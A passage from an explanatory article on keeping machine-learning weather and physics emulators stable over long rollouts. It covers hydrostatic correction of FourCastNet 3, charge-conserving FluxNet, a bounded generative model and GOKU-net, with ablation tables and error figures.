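where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the top and bottom, T is the average temperature with a small correction for humidity, R is the gas constant of dry air and g is gravitational acceleration. Between 50 and 100 hPa, roughly 16 to 20 kilometres up, warming the air by 1 °C thickens the layer by about 20 metres.

Most AI weather models predict temperature, humidity and the height of each pressure level as separate outputs. The thickness of the layer between two pressure levels can therefore be calculated from the predicted heights or from the predicted temperature and humidity, and the difference between the two results is called the hydrostatic residual.

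Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, tracked this residual in FourCastNet 3, a model that forecasts in six-hour steps and uses random noise to produce varied forecasts. They averaged the squared residual over the globe and 12 layers, then took the square root. Even real weather data give a value above zero, because 13 pressure levels can't capture every change of temperature with height. The warning threshold was equivalent to about 16 metres of height, 9% above the largest value in daily data from 2000 to 2015.

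Without correction, all 20 runs started in 2021 blew up within two years, 18 of them in the first year. In every run, the residual first crossed the threshold at least 58 days before the blow-up, with a median of 66 days. Global temperatures usually still looked normal at that point. Twenty days later, the median temperature at 100 hPa was 2.7 °C too low. After about 29 days, the global surface temperature was typically wrong by more than 10 °C, so the forecasts became impossible well before the numbers overflowed.

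In 10 of the 20 runs, the warning was interrupted when the residual dropped back below the threshold for a time. In the run with the longest warning, 293 days, the residual stayed above the threshold only for the last 84 days.

Wang and colleagues then built a corrector called HADRIAN, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. It does nothing until the residual first crosses the threshold. From then on, it adjusts each prediction before the model uses it as input:

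- **Hydrostatic adjustment** changes the heights of the six pressure levels from 50 to 300 hPa. Each step moves them at most a tenth of the way towards the heights that fit the predicted temperature and humidity, allowing for the residual normally present in real data.
- **The wind limiter** acts when the average westerly wind at 50 hPa near the equator stays at or above 80 m/s for two days. The highest value between 2000 and 2015 was 17.4 m/s.
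- **The surface limiter** acts when average surface temperatures are far too high or too low for their latitude, season and time of day, and moves them back towards the normal range.

With HADRIAN, all 40 runs, 20 started in 2021 and 20 in 2023, remained stable for two years, while none of the 40 uncorrected runs did. A run counted as stable if it finished and passed seven broad checks, such as a global surface temperature between 283 and 292 kelvin. The corrected runs kept 93 to 97% of the real variability of mid-latitude storms, so smoothing doesn't explain their stability. Aurora and SFNO, which are stable without correction, kept 67 to 86%.

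Five more corrected runs lasted 50 years without blowing up, but had no uncorrected runs for comparison. HADRIAN relies on averages and ranges from 2000 to 2015, and FourCastNet 3 receives no ocean temperatures. The runs therefore represent an unchanging climate and miss the warmth of 2023 to 2025.

### Does the imbalance cause the failure?

A rising residual before every failure doesn't prove that imbalance causes failure. Every uncorrected run failed, so any quantity that eventually drifted would also have seemed to predict failure. Removing parts of the corrector is a better test of the cause.

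| Active parts of HADRIAN | Stable runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| All three | 20 of 20 |
| No hydrostatic adjustment | 0 of 20 |
| No wind limiter | 8 of 20 |
| No surface limiter | 20 of 20 |
| Hydrostatic adjustment only | 9 of 20 |

Without hydrostatic adjustment, the runs lasted a median of 81 days after the first crossing, hardly longer than the 66 days with no correction at all. This is strong evidence that the wrong heights contribute to the failure. But adjusting them isn't always enough, since 12 of the 20 runs failed without the wind limiter. In the other eight, the full corrector never used the limiter.

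It is less clear how the imbalance does harm. In the real atmosphere, unbalanced air would accelerate up or down. FourCastNet 3 does not calculate that force, so an unbalanced state is only an input unlike those in its training data. Once HADRIAN corrected the inputs, the network's own predictions returned to normal levels of imbalance and crossed the threshold in at most 6.8% of steps. The adjustment may therefore work by returning the state to the visited region. The experiments did not include a test that changed the heights by the same amount without restoring the balance, which would help to separate the two explanations.

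Other models show that imbalance and failure can occur separately. Aurora's residual crossed the threshold after 351 days and stayed above it, yet the model remained stable. Pangu-Weather's residual never exceeded the range found in real data, but its predicted temperature at 850 hPa was 8.4 °C too low in the second year, and its Arctic seasonal swing shrank from 28.4 to 5.7 °C. The predicted pressure levels sank as the air cooled, so heights and temperatures still satisfied hydrostatic balance even though the climate was impossible.

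Restoring hydrostatic balance made FuXi's forecast worse. With hydrostatic adjustment alone, the residual first crossed the threshold on day 152 instead of day 26. But after a year, the global surface temperature was 12.9 °C too low, compared with 1.0 °C without the adjustment. The hydrostatic residual was one of several problems. FuXi's forecast had too much fine detail from day 5, before its heights and temperatures disagreed noticeably, and it later lost the balance between wind and pressure. Versions of HADRIAN adapted to GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and Aurora improved those models' forecasts, but Wang and colleagues ran only one corrected forecast for each.

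### Adding a penalty for breaking the law

Physics-informed neural networks, which usually take time as an input, use the governing equation as a soft constraint. For the frictionless spring, the loss would include the average of

(x″ + x)²

at chosen times, where x″ is the acceleration of the predicted position. The exact motion makes this zero.

If all the chosen times lie between t = 0 and t = 10, the penalty has no effect on the prediction at t = 100. A tanh network can satisfy the law closely within the record and still level off at a constant later. Wang, Maddix and colleagues, who developed AutoODE, likewise concluded that such networks can't forecast beyond the time range they were trained on.

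Choosing times up to t = 100 would extend the penalty to the whole forecast. The network would then be solving a known equation over that period instead of extrapolating from data. Even so, a small penalty does not guarantee a physically possible forecast. Suppose the predicted swing shrinks steadily from its full size to zero over 50 time units. The average penalty over that time is only about 2/50², or 0.0008, although the spring has lost all its energy without friction. After that there is no penalty, because a mass at rest in the centre satisfies the equation exactly.

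Removing this error could lower the network's loss, but training has to find that improvement and balance it against the other loss terms. Penalizing the error over a rollout can help more than penalizing it at single steps, but doesn't guarantee its removal.

### Conserving charge exactly

*Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2026) compares soft and hard constraints on a simulated gas of electrons and ions between two walls. The simulation divides the space into 16 cells. No particles cross the walls, so the total charge stays constant. The charge determines the electric potential, which moves the particles.

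One network predicts the next densities and potential directly. Its training loss penalises negative densities and changes in total charge. The alternative, Conservative FluxNet, calculates how many particles cross each boundary between cells:

new density = old density − (time step / cell width) × (flow out on the right − flow in on the left).

Whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so only rounding can change the total. A physical formula supplies most of the flow, and a neural network adds a small correction.

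The researchers also tried several partial repairs to the direct network. The table shows the mean squared rollout errors for the predicted state and the total charge.

| Model | State error | Charge error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct network | 42.3 | 4.48 |
| Direct, potential calculated from the charge | 25.3 | 0.260 |
| Direct, total charge corrected at each step | 67.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Direct, trained on four-step rollouts | 27.1 | 2.77 |
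| Conservative FluxNet | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same solver without a neural network | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The soft penalty did not keep the total charge constant. Correcting the total at each step did, but it made the forecast less accurate. The correction adds the same density of electrons or ions to every cell, which puts charge in the wrong places and changes the electric potential.

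Calculating the potential from the charge removed one contradiction between the outputs and cut the state error by 40%. The missing link therefore accounted for some of the error, but not most of it.

Most of the advantage in the last two rows came from knowing the equations, so these rows do not show that conservation alone is enough. The training data came from almost the same solver that Conservative FluxNet contains, with the same formula for the flow, and that solver did best with no learning. When Wang, Wei and Ling added a hidden flow to the data, the state error was 0.0404 with the neural correction and 0.0406 without it, compared with 1.56 for the direct network.

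Conservative FluxNet had a lower one-step error than the direct network in only 19 of 64 versions of the test, but a lower rollout error in 60. In one of the other four, the direct network's rollout error was 0.014 and Conservative FluxNet's was 0.040, even though only Conservative FluxNet conserved charge.

The same experiments show that it matters how a model avoids negative densities, because changing a density from −0.02 to zero creates particles. Conservative FluxNet instead reduces the flow out of a cell before the cell can lose more than it holds. In a separate test, raising the penalty on negative densities reduced the direct network's peak share of negative predictions during training from 19% to 2.5%, but never to zero.

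A hard limit can also hide an instability. On a finer grid of 64 cells, the solver's densities started near 1, but before correction they fell as low as −19.7. The limiter and a final safeguard made them non-negative again, so they looked physically possible even though the calculation had become unstable.

### A proof that forecasts stay bounded

A model can also rule out blow-up without containing the system's equations. Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, designed a generative model with this property. To produce each new state, it starts from the current one and follows a random process whose average rate of change has the form

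F + Ax + Dx + Sx.

Here x is the changing state. Neural networks supply F and the matrices A, D and S, but the design restricts each of them. The size of F cannot exceed a maximum, M. A and S cannot increase the size of x, and D shrinks it at a rate of at least γ. Whenever the size of x exceeds M/γ, D therefore shrinks x faster than F can grow it. The random noise adds only a limited amount.

Massy and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the next state is at most e^(−γ) times the current squared size, plus a constant. With γ = 1, the value they generally use, the factor is 0.37. A state far from the centre therefore moves back towards it on average. They also prove that long rollouts settle into a single set of statistics, even under a constant outside push of any strength.

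This guarantee covers stability, not accuracy, so if M is large, the model may still predict speeds or temperatures far beyond physical limits. The proof also covers only the continuous random process, which a computer simulates in finite steps.

The researchers tested the model on Lorenz-96, a simplified atmosphere with variables arranged in a ring. An otherwise similar model without the restrictions came close to the correct statistics but eventually diverged. Another version stayed stable because a hard constraint rescaled every state to the average energy of the training data. It reproduced the normal statistics well but responded wrongly to an added outside force, which changes the energy. The model with the proof responded accurately.

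In a harder version, the models were given 36 slow variables but not the 360 fast ones that affect them. A diffusion model with 500,000 parameters became unstable, even though it had the lowest validation loss of the diffusion models tested. The restricted model was stable at every size. Under an oscillating force of increasing amplitude, it predicted the average response well, but its variance predictions became less accurate over time.

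### Known equations with unknown constants

The strongest link between predicted quantities is the full set of equations. *Generative ODE Modeling with Known Unknowns* (Linial, Ravid and colleagues, 2021) uses known equations even when the data don't directly show the quantities in them. In one test, the data are videos of a pendulum whose length is unknown. The researchers scale every image so that the length can't be read from a single frame and has to be inferred from the motion.

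The GOKU-net model has three parts. One set of networks estimates the pendulum's length, starting angle and starting speed from the video. A numerical solver then applies the pendulum equation to calculate later angles, and another network turns each angle into an image. Training adjusts the networks until the reconstructed video matches the original, while the equation stays fixed.

Linial and colleagues report that GOKU-net extrapolates much better than purely data-driven models and needs far less training data. They tested it on single and double pendulums and on a model of the heart and blood vessels. Unlike AutoODE, which fits the constants to each series separately, GOKU-net estimates them with a trained network, so it could still make large errors on a pendulum much longer than those in its training videos.

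Such an error would usually leave the forecast possible but wrong. For small swings, a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length, so estimating the length 4% too high makes the period about 2% too long. The forecast gradually falls behind the real pendulum, although a pendulum of the estimated length could move exactly as predicted. An error in the equation is more serious. If the equation leaves out friction, the solver predicts that the pendulum will swing at full amplitude forever, which the real one cannot do.
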